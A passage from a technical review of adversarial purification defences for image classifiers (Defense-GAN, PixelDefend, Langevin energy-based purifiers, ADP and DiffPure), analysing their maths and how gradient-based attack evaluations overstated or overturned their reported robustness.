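where $p$ is the model's density, $d$ is a distance and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With squared Euclidean distance and $\lambda = 1/(2\sigma^2)$, the solution is the peak of the posterior whose mean an ideal denoiser returns. Defense-GAN restricts the search to images that a generator network can produce, and minimises the distance. PixelDefend limits the distance and maximises the probability. Langevin samplers start from the input and take a limited number of random steps towards more probable images, which keeps them near the input without an explicit distance term.

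### Are adversarial examples improbable images?

The search makes sense only if adversarial examples are less probable than clean images. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tested this on CIFAR-10 using a PixelCNN, a network that computes the probability of an image exactly. The adversarial examples were made by attacking a separate classifier with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255, and their probabilities were typically several orders of magnitude below those of clean images. The difference per pixel value is small, because the probability of an image is a product over 3,072 values, and a factor of a million comes to only 0.0065 bits per value.

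The gap was still large enough to detect. Song and colleagues compared each input's probability with those of the $N$ training images. If $T$ of these images are no more probable than the input, the p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$, and a low value marks the input as unusual. The p-values were nearly uniform for clean test images, as expected, but clearly not for adversarial examples, though the deviation was smaller for attacks that minimize the perturbation.

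A control in the same experiment weakens the argument for purification. Random perturbations of the same size also made images improbable, but they didn't damage the classifier's accuracy in the same way. Low probability therefore doesn't cause the misclassification, and a purifier could restore an image's probability without removing the part of the perturbation that does. High probability doesn't ensure a correct label either, since the classifier mislabelled about 8% of the clean, natural test images.

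### Defense-GAN: projecting onto a generator's range

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a short random vector $z$, the latent code, into an image, while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used a trained generator to purify an input $x$ as follows.

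1. Draw $R$ random codes as starting points.
2. From each one, run $L$ steps of gradient descent on the reconstruction error $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$.
3. Take the code $z^*$ with the smallest error and pass $G(z^*)$ to the classifier.

The restarts are needed because the error has many local minima. Samangouei and colleagues expected clean images to lie near the generator's range, the set of images it can produce, and adversarial images to lie further away. They cited a result that, with enough capacity and ideal training, the average error of the best reconstruction goes to zero. Clean images would then pass through almost unchanged, and the classifier would need no retraining.

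A real generator reconstructs images imperfectly, which limits clean accuracy. Let $e(x)$ be the distance from a correctly classified image $x$ to its reconstruction, and $r(x)$ the distance from $x$ to the nearest image with a different label. The reconstruction is guaranteed to keep the label only if $e(x) < r(x)$. For ordinary classifiers $r(x)$ is tiny. Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier needed a mean distortion of 0.30, which is about 1.4 of the 255 brightness levels if spread evenly over all pixel values. Reconstruction errors can usually be larger than this without changing the label, because they are not directed at the decision boundary.

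Information lost in reconstruction sets a harder limit on accuracy. The classifier receives only $G(z^*)$, so if two images from different classes have the same reconstruction, it must misclassify at least one of them. Fashion-MNIST has ten equally common classes, so a generator that turned every sandal into a typical trainer would limit clean accuracy, and therefore robust accuracy, to 90%. Retraining the classifier on reconstructions helps it cope with blur but cannot recover distinctions that the generator has erased.

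Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose small greyscale images are comparatively easy to generate. They argued that white-box attacks would be difficult because gradients tend to vanish or explode when backpropagated through $L$ steps of gradient descent, each of which includes the whole generator.

Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by changing variables, a technique they call reparameterisation. They searched over latent codes instead of pixels, looking for a $z$ such that

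$$\|G(z) - x\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad g(G(z)) \ne y.$$

The image $G(z)$ already lies in the generator's range, so a perfect projection returns it unchanged and the classifier mislabels it. The attacker needs gradients only through $G$ and the classifier $g$, both ordinary networks. On MNIST, this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% under perfect projection onto the range of $G$, the idea behind Defense-GAN.

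The real Defense-GAN was harder to break. Its accuracy under attack was 55% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.005. (Athalye and colleagues normalise this distance by the number of pixels, so the budget is on a different scale from the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.) They attribute the remaining accuracy to imperfections in the defence. Gradient descent does not always recover the attacker's code, and may produce a different image that the classifier labels correctly. The 55% therefore depends on the purifier failing to solve its optimisation problem, so a better solver could make the system less robust.

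It isn't surprising that a generator can produce images that a classifier gets wrong. The latent codes form a connected space and $G$ is continuous, so one can move gradually from the code of a 3 to the code of an 8 without leaving the generator's range, and the predicted label has to change somewhere along the way. This doesn't guarantee that such images lie within the budget of a clean image, but the 0% result on MNIST shows that they can. An attacker who is not bound by a budget can also use a generative model to make adversarial images directly. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) notes that these may defeat Defense-GAN because they contain no explicit perturbation to remove.

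### PixelDefend: raising the probability pixel by pixel

PixelDefend uses the PixelCNN itself as the purifier. The network reads an image row by row and predicts each pixel value from those before it, which gives

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Song and colleagues wanted the most probable image within an $\ell_\infty$ distance $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ of the input. They chose this distance to be somewhat larger than the expected attack budget, so that the original clean image would lie within the search region. Finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable, and gradient-based optimisers did poorly, so they used a greedy procedure. For each pixel value in turn:

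1. Compute the network's probabilities for all 256 possible values, given the pixels already purified.
2. Discard the values that differ from the input's by more than $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$.
3. Replace the pixel value with the most probable one that remains.

The greedy procedure can miss the most probable image. Suppose the first pixel has two permitted values, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their best continuations have probabilities 0.5 and 0.9. The procedure picks the first value and reaches an image with probability 0.30, although the second value could have led to one with probability 0.36. The procedure is also slow, since a CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 choices in sequence.

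Song and colleagues reported that PixelDefend raised accuracy against the strongest attack they tried from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10, and from 63% to 84% on Fashion-MNIST. Their attacks were zero-knowledge, computed against the classifier alone, and the 70% figure is for PixelDefend combined with an adversarially trained classifier. For an ordinary classifier, Athalye and colleagues quote 46% from the original work, while Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) quote 61% in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*.

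Choosing the most probable of 256 values has no useful derivative, because a small change to the input either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it to another value. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA with the identity. This approximation works well because PixelDefend never changes a pixel by more than $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$, so most of what the attacker adds to the input remains in the output. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

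### Langevin sampling with an energy-based model

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, replaced the search for one best image with random sampling. Their energy-based model is a convolutional network $U$ that assigns a single number, the energy, to each image. The density is

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-U(x)}}{Z},$$

so images with low energy are probable. Nobody can compute the constant $Z$, which is an integral over all possible images, but it disappears from the gradient: $\nabla \log p(x) = -\nabla U(x)$. The sampler starts at the input, $X_0 = x'$, and repeats the Langevin update

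$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k) + \tau Z_k,$$

where each $Z_k$ is a fresh vector of standard normal noise. Hill and colleagues used $\tau = 0.01$ and 1,500 steps.

A single pixel with a Gaussian density shows what the two terms do. Let $U(x) = (x-\mu)^2/(2s^2)$ and $a = \tau^2/(2s^2)$. After $K$ steps, the distance between the pixel's expected value and $\mu$ has been multiplied by $(1-a)^K$, while the random spread approaches $s$. If $s = 0.1$, a perturbation of 8/255, or 0.031, still shifts the mean by 0.019 after 100 steps, but by less than 0.00002 after 1,500 steps, which is negligible compared with a spread of 0.1.

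In this example the gradient removes the perturbation, and the noise keeps every input from collapsing to the single most probable value. A real energy function has many local minima, and gradient descent alone would stop at the nearest one, which is determined by the attacker's input. Noise moves the image over the low barriers between minima and through a range of similar images, until the result depends little on the starting point. When Hill and colleagues reduced the noise, the sampler produced oversaturated colours, and when they increased it, the images stayed noisy.

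A sampler that ran for long enough would erase the class too, and in the limit its output would be a random draw from $p$, independent of the input. The defence relies on an intermediate period, which Hill and colleagues call metastable, when the image has moved freely within its valley but has not yet left it. The valleys must also match the classifier's classes. Hill and colleagues found that they did, without retraining the classifier, if the energy-based model still produced realistic images after long runs.

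Many energy-based models trained with Adam, the usual optimiser, produce realistic images after short sampling runs but oversaturated ones after long runs. Hill and colleagues fixed this by switching to plain stochastic gradient descent after the first 50,000 of 150,000 training updates. Against a zero-knowledge PGD attack at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 1,500 steps of their sampler gave 84.1% clean and 78.9% robust accuracy. Two earlier energy-based models reached only 37.5% and 23.8% robust accuracy with the same number of steps. With only 10 steps of Hill and colleagues' sampler, clean accuracy rose to 95.9% but robust accuracy fell to 0.01%.

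For the adaptive test, Hill and colleagues combined BPDA with EOT. Each attack ran for 50 steps, averaged the gradient over 15 purifications per step, and restarted five times. A perturbation succeeded only if it changed the label obtained by averaging the class scores of 150 purifications. Robust accuracy on the full test set was 54.9%, compared with 45.8% for standard adversarial training. The comparison favours the purifier, because PGD attacks an adversarially trained classifier with exact gradients, whereas BPDA did not differentiate through the purifier's 1,500 Langevin steps.

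Hill and colleagues also gave a reason why BPDA might struggle. They measured the sampler's Lyapunov exponent,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{|\delta X(t)|}{|\delta X(0)|},$$

the rate at which two neighbouring trajectories separate. At the noise strength used in the defence it was slightly positive, which makes the dynamics chaotic. They argued that this is an effective defence because the attacker cannot obtain informative gradients through a chaotic process. But the same argument describes an obfuscated gradient, and leaves open whether adversarial perturbations exist. The label comes from an average over many runs, and an average can respond smoothly to the input even when individual trajectories do not.

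### Following a learned score

Running more than a thousand steps for every image is expensive. Yoon and colleagues found a faster method, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), by changing how the generative model learns. Maximum-likelihood training fits the energy and yields its gradient as a by-product, so a slightly wrong energy can have a badly wrong gradient. Yoon and colleagues trained a network $s_\theta$ to estimate the score directly, by denoising images with many different amounts of Gaussian noise. Their purifier is

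$$x_0 = x' + \varepsilon,\quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s_\theta(x_{t-1}).$$

ADP adds noise only once, at the start, and every later step is deterministic, although papers often group it with Langevin samplers. It takes a tiny trial step to measure how fast the score changes, then chooses the step size $\alpha$ to shrink the score by 5%. It stops when the score is small. The final prediction averages the classifier's outputs over ten runs with different noise.

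*PurSAMERE* (2026) points out that a purifier that stops where the score vanishes may have stopped at a saddle of the density, or at a false zero caused by errors in the score network. It proposes minimising the expected reconstruction error instead. The two-image example from the discussion of ideal denoisers has such a point. With clean values $-1$ and $+1$, the score at 0 is zero, so a deterministic purifier that starts there never moves. Adding noise at the start makes it very unlikely that a run begins exactly at such a point.

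Yoon and colleagues added noise for a different reason, to "screen out" the perturbation. Their noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value, eight times an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, but this per-pixel comparison exaggerates how well the noise hides the perturbation. A perturbation that uses the full budget at every pixel value has Euclidean length 1.74, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.25. The perturbation therefore shifts the noisy image by seven standard deviations, and anyone who knew the clean image and the perturbation could detect it almost every time. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the shift is only two standard deviations. The noise can hide most of a small $\ell_2$ perturbation, but at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget the denoising steps have to remove much of the perturbation.

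The amount of noise had a large effect on the results for CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.4% | 66.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 93.1% | 87.1% | 41.1% |
| 0.15 | 90.4% | 86.3% | 57.7% |
| 0.25 | 86.1% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
| 0.40 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 69.7% |

Yoon and colleagues report 80.2% accuracy in their main results for $\sigma = 0.25$ and PGD on the classifier alone. A defender who tested only against zero-knowledge attacks would have chosen $\sigma = 0.10$, where an adaptive attack leaves barely 41% accuracy.

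With no noise, accuracy under BPDA was 76.9%, far above the 6.1% with a little noise. The gap is more likely due to BPDA failing against the deterministic version than to the different step sizes the two versions used. An attack that estimated gradients only from queries reduced the deterministic version's accuracy to 47.6%, and a query attack beating a gradient attack is a standard symptom of obfuscated gradients. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the gradient attack was stronger, with accuracy at 70.0% under BPDA with EOT and 80.8% under the query attack. Yoon and colleagues took this as evidence that noise had fixed the weakness, but the evidence is weak because random purification also makes a query attack's estimates noisier.

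Lee and Kim later differentiated ADP directly. On 512 CIFAR-10 images at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, accuracy was 66.9% under BPDA and 33.5% under PGD with full gradients, averaged over 20 draws at each of 200 steps. Adding steps or draws to BPDA would not have revealed this weakness. When Yoon and colleagues raised the number of steps from 40 to 100, accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.7%, and raising the number of draws from 15 to 50 lowered it to 67.6%. The attack had nearly converged by the usual check, but it used the wrong gradient. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, where the noise hides more of the perturbation, ADP kept 73.3% accuracy under full gradients.

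### Full gradients through 1,500 steps

No comparable test of the energy-based purifier appeared until May 2026. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, differentiated through all 1,500 Langevin steps by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing the rest. They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, using 100 attack steps with 20 purifications each. The defended system had 85.7% clean accuracy and 6.1% robust accuracy in the final evaluation, which used 50 purifications per image.

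The 6.1% and the 54.9% from 2020 come from different purifiers, though Du and colleagues present them together as if they described one defence. Hill is an author of both papers, and the 2026 model has the same architecture and number of steps as the 2020 one, but it has new weights and a different activation function (the simple non-linear function that a network applies between its layers). The original used leaky ReLU, which is two straight lines joined at a kink, while the new model uses a smooth curve of similar shape.

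The change was necessary because the purifier already contains a gradient. Differentiating one Langevin step gives

$$\frac{\partial X_{k+1}}{\partial X_k} = I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(X_k),$$

so the attack needs the second derivatives of the energy. With leaky ReLU, $U$ consists of flat pieces and its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Each factor is then the identity, and so is their product over 1,500 steps. BPDA with the identity therefore computes the exact derivative of the original purifier, yet that derivative is of little use to an attacker. The gradient of $U$ changes only by jumping at the kinks. A perturbation of realistic size can cross many of them, but a derivative describes an infinitely small change, which crosses none. The smooth activation spreads each jump over a short interval, so the second derivatives register it.

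The results for the two models, all on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, are:

| Energy-based purifier | Attack | Purifications per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as reported in 2020 | BPDA with EOT, fixed step size | 150 | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| Original, retested in 2026 | BPDA with EOT, adaptive step size | 50 | 81.1% | 53.5% |
| Smooth | BPDA with EOT, adaptive step size | 50 | 84.5% | 55.1% |
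| Smooth | BPDA with EOT, fixed step size | 50 | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Smooth | PGD with EOT, full gradients | 50 | 84.5% | 6.1% |

Under the same version of BPDA, the original model scores 53.5% and the smooth model 55.1%. The small difference suggests that the smooth activation did not make the purifier much weaker, and that the original is probably vulnerable too. This isn't proven, because nobody has yet attacked the original model with informative gradients. Du and colleagues leave defences with non-smooth activations to future work. An attacker could start by testing the original model on adversarial images made against the smooth one, or by using the original for the forward pass and the smooth model's derivatives for the backward pass.

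Averaging gradients over 20 purifications was enough to defeat the smooth model on nearly all the images it had classified correctly, even though chaotic dynamics should make gradients through 1,500 steps erratic. The smooth model did better at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, with 41.8% robust accuracy.

### Why approximate gradients flattered slow samplers

The derivative of a Langevin purifier is a product with one factor per step:

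$$J_f = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big(I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(X_k)\Big).$$

BPDA replaces every factor with the identity. This is a close approximation for a single step, since $\tau^2/2$ is only 0.00005, but the errors multiply. If each step shrinks a change in one direction by 0.1% and stretches a change in another by 0.1%, then after 1,500 steps the first is 0.22 times its original size and the second is 4.5 times. The second direction is then 20 times as useful to the attacker, but BPDA treats the two as equal. Over ten steps, the two would differ by only 2%.

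How much a defence can change an image matters as well as the number of steps. PixelDefend is also slow, with 3,072 choices per image, but BPDA broke it because no pixel could change by more than $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$. A Langevin sampler has no such limit. Without the gradient term, 1,500 steps would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.39 to every pixel value, 12 times the attack budget. The sampler may rebuild much of the image, so the identity is a poor approximation of it.

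Limits on memory and computing time then kept researchers from noticing the problem. Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate state, so it needs more memory with each step. When Du and colleagues tried it on a single CIFAR-10 image, the graphics processor ran out of memory beyond 150 of the 1,500 steps. BPDA doesn't need to store these states, and Lee and Kim report that most designers of iterative purifiers came to regard it as the strongest available attack. Even with BPDA, the 2020 evaluation took about two and a half days on four graphics processors, which left little computing time for stronger attacks.

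Fast purifiers can suffer from the same error, as DISCO's collapse under exact gradients showed. That test took little enough compute for Lee and Kim to run it within about a year of DISCO's publication, whereas the energy-based purifier's 54.9% was not overturned for six years.

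## DiffPure: adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

The energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues follows the density of clean images at every step, even though its input is not a clean image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which avoids this mismatch. DiffPure adds a chosen amount of Gaussian noise to the input, then removes the noise in many small steps, each guided by a score that a diffusion model has learned for the noise level at that step. Diffusion models learn to remove such noise during training, so Nie and colleagues could use published models without modifying them. They also left the classifiers unchanged.

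### The forward process

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, describe the noising as a continuous process. Time runs from $t=0$, the original image, to $t=1$, where almost nothing but noise remains. Over a short interval $dt$ the image changes by

$$dx = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,dw.$$

Here $w$ is a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk. Over an interval of length $h$, it adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $h$ to each pixel value. The first term shrinks the image towards zero, and the second adds noise at a matching rate, so data with variance 1 keep that variance. DiffPure uses Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, for which $\beta$ rises linearly from 0.1 to 20.

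The purifier can jump straight to the noise level $t^*$, because the shrinkage factors multiply and the independent noises add up to a single Gaussian. For an attacked image $x'$ and a vector $n$ of standard normal noise,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,n, \qquad \alpha = \exp\!\Big(-\int_0^{t^*}\!\beta(s)\,ds\Big) = e^{-0.1t^* - 9.95\,t^{*2}}.$$

Many papers divide the process into 1,000 steps and give the noise level as a number of steps, so $t^*=0.1$ equals 100 forward steps.

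### The reverse process

Running a diffusion process backwards in time gives another diffusion process, a result from 1982 on which Song and colleagues built their method. For the forward process above, the reverse equation is

$$dx = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x + 2\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\big]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w,$$

where $dt$ is now negative, $\bar w$ is a Wiener process running backwards, and $p_t$ is the density of clean images after noising for time $t$. The only unknown is the score $\nabla_x\log p_t$, and the network $s_\theta(x,t)$ estimates it. DiffPure starts at $x(t^*)$ and takes steps of size $h=0.001$:

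$$x_{t-h} = x_t + \tfrac{h}{2}\beta(t)\big[x_t + 2s_\theta(x_t,t)\big] + \sqrt{h\,\beta(t)}\;z,$$

with fresh standard normal noise $z$ each time. Every step reverses a little of the shrinkage, moves the image towards more probable ones at the current noise level, and adds a small amount of new noise. At $t^*=0.1$ there are 100 such steps, after which the classifier labels the result.

If the score were exact and $x(t^*)$ came from a clean image, the output would be a random draw from the posterior, so it would avoid the blur of the posterior mean. In DiffPure, $x(t^*)$ comes from an attacked image, so this property doesn't guarantee a correct result.

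### Noise brings the distributions together

Nie and colleagues justified the method with two theorems. Theorem 3.1 concerns the distribution $p_t$ of noised clean images and the distribution $q_t$ of noised attacked images. They proved that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them never rises:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\int p_t(x)\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x) - \nabla\log q_t(x)\big\|^2 dx \;\le\; 0.$$

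The integrand is a square, so the divergence falls until the two distributions are the same. *NADD* (2026), a later variant of DiffPure, cites this theorem to explain why noise helps.

The theorem shows that the divergence between the two distributions decreases as noise is added, but not by how much. At $t=1$ both distributions are nearly the same Gaussian, so the divergence must become small at some point, but this may happen only after the noise has destroyed the image. The proof also isn't specific to adversarial examples. It applies equally to photographs of cats and dogs, which noise makes harder to tell apart.

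Even a small divergence wouldn't guarantee correct labels, because $p_t$ and $q_t$ are distributions of images without their labels. Suppose that half of all images show cats and half show dogs, and that an attacker could replace every cat with a dog and every dog with a cat. The divergence would be zero because the two distributions would be identical, yet every label would be wrong. No attacker can do this with small perturbations, but the theorem doesn't assume that perturbations are small.

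### How well the noise hides a perturbation

The formula for $x(t^*)$ shows how large the noise is compared with the perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 image at $t^*=0.1$, $\alpha = e^{-0.1095} = 0.896$. Diffusion models of this kind usually scale pixel values to between $-1$ and 1, which doubles the attacker's $\ell_\infty$ limit from 8/255 to 0.063. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by this maximum has Euclidean length 3.48, or 3.29 after it is scaled by $\sqrt\alpha$. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.322 per pixel value and a Euclidean length of about 17.9.

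The noise is thus more than five times as long as the perturbation. As with ADP, however, its standard deviation along the perturbation's direction is only as large as its standard deviation in a single pixel value. The perturbation therefore shifts the noised image by about ten standard deviations ($3.29/0.322$), compared with seven for ADP.

The same calculation at other noise levels gives:

| Noise level $t^*$ | Remaining image contrast | Noise per pixel value | Shift from $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Shift from $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
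|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99% | 0.11 | 31.7 s.d. | 9.1 s.d. |
| 0.075 | 97% | 0.25 | 13.6 s.d. | 3.9 s.d. |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.32 | 10.2 s.d. | 2.9 s.d. |
| 0.15 | 89% | 0.46 | 6.7 s.d. | 1.9 s.d. |
| 0.2 | 81% | 0.58 | 4.8 s.d. | 1.4 s.d. |
| 0.3 | 63% | 0.78 | 2.8 s.d. | 0.8 s.d. |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.96 | 1.0 s.d. | 0.3 s.d. |

The shift from a full $\ell_\infty$ perturbation doesn't fall to one standard deviation until $t^*=0.5$, when little of a CIFAR-10 image is left. With the same noise and the same change per pixel, the shift for a 224 by 224 image is seven times as many standard deviations as for a CIFAR-10 image, because the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm is seven times as large.

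Comparing single pixels is misleading here too, because the classifier receives every pixel. *Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) counts two noised values as overlapping when their means are at most six standard deviations apart. For one pixel value and a change of 8/255, this happens at $t^*=0.001$, the first of the thousand steps. Along the direction of the whole perturbation, it happens only at $t^*=0.17$, well above the level that DiffPure uses.

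### A bound on the distance from the clean image

Theorem 3.2 bounds how far the purified image $\hat x$ can lie from the clean image $x$. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\|\hat x - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\eta + \gamma\,C_s,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\gamma=\frac12\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$, and $C_s$ is twice an assumed upper limit on the length of the score. For an image with $d$ values,

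$$C_\eta=\sqrt{2d+4\sqrt{d\log(1/\eta)}+4\log(1/\eta)}.$$

For the same CIFAR-10 example, $\gamma=0.055$ and $\|\delta\|$ is about 3.5. The second term is 27.5 at 95% confidence, and at least 26.7 at any confidence. The third term depends on the score, whose length for a noised image is roughly $55/0.322$, where 55 is the length of the standard normal noise. This term adds about 19, which brings the total to near 50, while the attacked image is only 3.5 from the clean one before purification. A plain grey image is about 28 from a typical CIFAR-10 image, so the theorem doesn't rule out a purifier that turns every image grey.

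The bound is loose because the proof adds the length of the noise to the length of the score's correction, although the two should cancel. The bound depends on the score only through its length, so it would also hold for a network whose score vectors all pointed the wrong way. It also grows with $t^*$, starting from $\|\delta\|$ at $t^*=0$, where no purification takes place. Nie and colleagues reasonably used it to argue for keeping $t^*$ small, but it cannot show that any positive $t^*$ helps.

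### Removing a perturbation without hiding it

Since the noise doesn't hide an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation at DiffPure's usual setting, the reverse process has to remove most of it. An example that Nie and colleagues worked out to check their gradients can show how this might happen. Suppose that clean images vary along some direction like a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, and that the score is exact. The share of a perturbation in that direction that survives purification is then

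$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha s^2}{1-\alpha+\alpha s^2}.$$

At $t^*=0.1$, 8% of the perturbation remains if $s=0.1$, and 90% if $s=1$. At $t^*=0.2$, 2% and 66% remain, respectively. The purifier therefore removes most of a perturbation in directions where clean images hardly vary and keeps most of it in directions where they vary a lot.

The purifier shrinks genuine detail by the same factor. If a clean image differs from the average image along that direction, only a share $\kappa$ of the difference survives on average, because the purifier cannot distinguish it from a perturbation. Adding more noise therefore removes more of the image's detail along with the perturbation. Photographs are not Gaussian, but the same trade-off appears in the experiments.

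### Choosing the noise level

Nie and colleagues varied $t^*$ on CIFAR-10 with a standard classifier, WideResNet-28-10. They ran AutoAttack at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 and $\ell_2$ 0.5, and StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell. The best values of $t^*$ for the three attacks were 0.075, 0.1 and 0.15.

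The paper assigns 0.075 to the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 0.1 to the $\ell_2$ attack, but these values are probably swapped. Nie and colleagues then infer from the $\ell_2$ attack needing the least noise that it perturbs images least, and their main experiments use 0.1 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.075 for $\ell_2$.

Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, PGD with averaged gradients, which they also used on ADP. They varied the number of forward steps from 30 to 300, which raises the noise variance from 0.012 to 0.606. To make exact gradients feasible to compute, they used only five denoising steps in both the defence and the attack. At $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked near 200 steps ($t^*=0.2$). It was 44.8% at 100 steps and 50.4% at 200. Clean accuracy fell as the number of steps increased.

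The peak is at about twice the noise level that Nie and colleagues used. The switch from AutoAttack to PGD probably doesn't explain this. Lee and Kim found that AutoAttack's disadvantage relative to PGD grew with the number of forward steps, so testing with AutoAttack should have put the peak at an even higher noise level. The other differences are the gradients, which Nie and colleagues approximated, and the number of denoising steps. A weak attack can mislead a defender about the best noise level, as the results for ADP showed.

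The right amount of noise also depends on the classifier. When Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, its accuracy under the same kind of attack fell from 69.0% without purification to 58.2% with 100 steps of noise and 53.0% with 200. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that DiffPure made such classifiers more robust. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the usual trade-off for a ResNet-50, but little difference between $t^*=0.1$ and 0.15 for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

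How much noise can be added also depends on the task. On CelebA-HQ, a set of large portraits of celebrities, Nie and colleagues used $t^*=0.4$ and 0.5 when classifying whether a person wears glasses. Clean accuracy was still about 94%, since glasses are large enough in these pictures to remain recognisable at far higher noise levels than the objects in CIFAR-10 images.

Zhang and colleagues argued for a forward process that adds noise without shrinking the image. They wrote that shrinking makes two nearby images indistinguishable too early. On MNIST, their alternative gave similar robust accuracy at nearly every time setting and beat the best result with shrinking. But dividing $x(t^*)$ by $\sqrt\alpha$ turns a shrunken, noised image into an unshrunken one with noise of standard deviation $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, and loses no information. The two processes reach equivalent noise levels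 at different times, so the time at which two images overlap is no reason to prefer either process. Any advantage must come from the trained networks or the spacing of the steps.

### The results reported in 2022

Nie and colleagues wanted to attack the purifier and classifier together with AutoAttack, which needs gradients through all the denoising steps. They computed them with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation instead of storing every intermediate image. They ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for random defences, with gradients averaged over 20 purifications, and reported the lower accuracy. The attacks were so slow that they used only 512 test images. Their main results, next to the best adversarially trained classifier without extra training data in the same comparison, were:

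| Dataset and classifier | Budget | $t^*$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 0.1 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 0.075 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 0.15 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 0.15 | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

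DiffPure was trained without adversarial examples, yet it seemed to beat classifiers trained against the same attack used in the test. Its lead on CIFAR-10 did not last. A year later, Lee and Kim attacked it using better gradients and measured only 46.84% robust accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255. Liu and Wei credit the early diffusion purifiers with prompting work on similar defences for audio and three-dimensional point clouds.

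The evaluation was unusually strict for its time. BPDA with EOT, which was then the standard test for purifiers, left DiffPure with 81.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, almost 11 points more than AutoAttack did. Square Attack, which only queries the system's outputs, left 85.42% accuracy, and Nie and colleagues took this as direct evidence that gradient masking was not a problem. This argument is as weak here as it was for ADP, which is also randomised.

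They also attacked the diffusion model alone, by maximising the squared error between its output and its input. This left 85.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, compared with 75.91% when they used the same algorithm to attack the purifier and classifier together. Perturbations that make the purifier change the picture a lot are evidently less effective at fooling the classifier than perturbations optimised against both.

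The most striking claim concerned attacks that adversarial training had not anticipated. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure at $t^*=0.125$ with published results for adversarially trained classifiers, all using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ 1.0 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
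| Trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Trained against $\ell_2$ attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Trained against StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |

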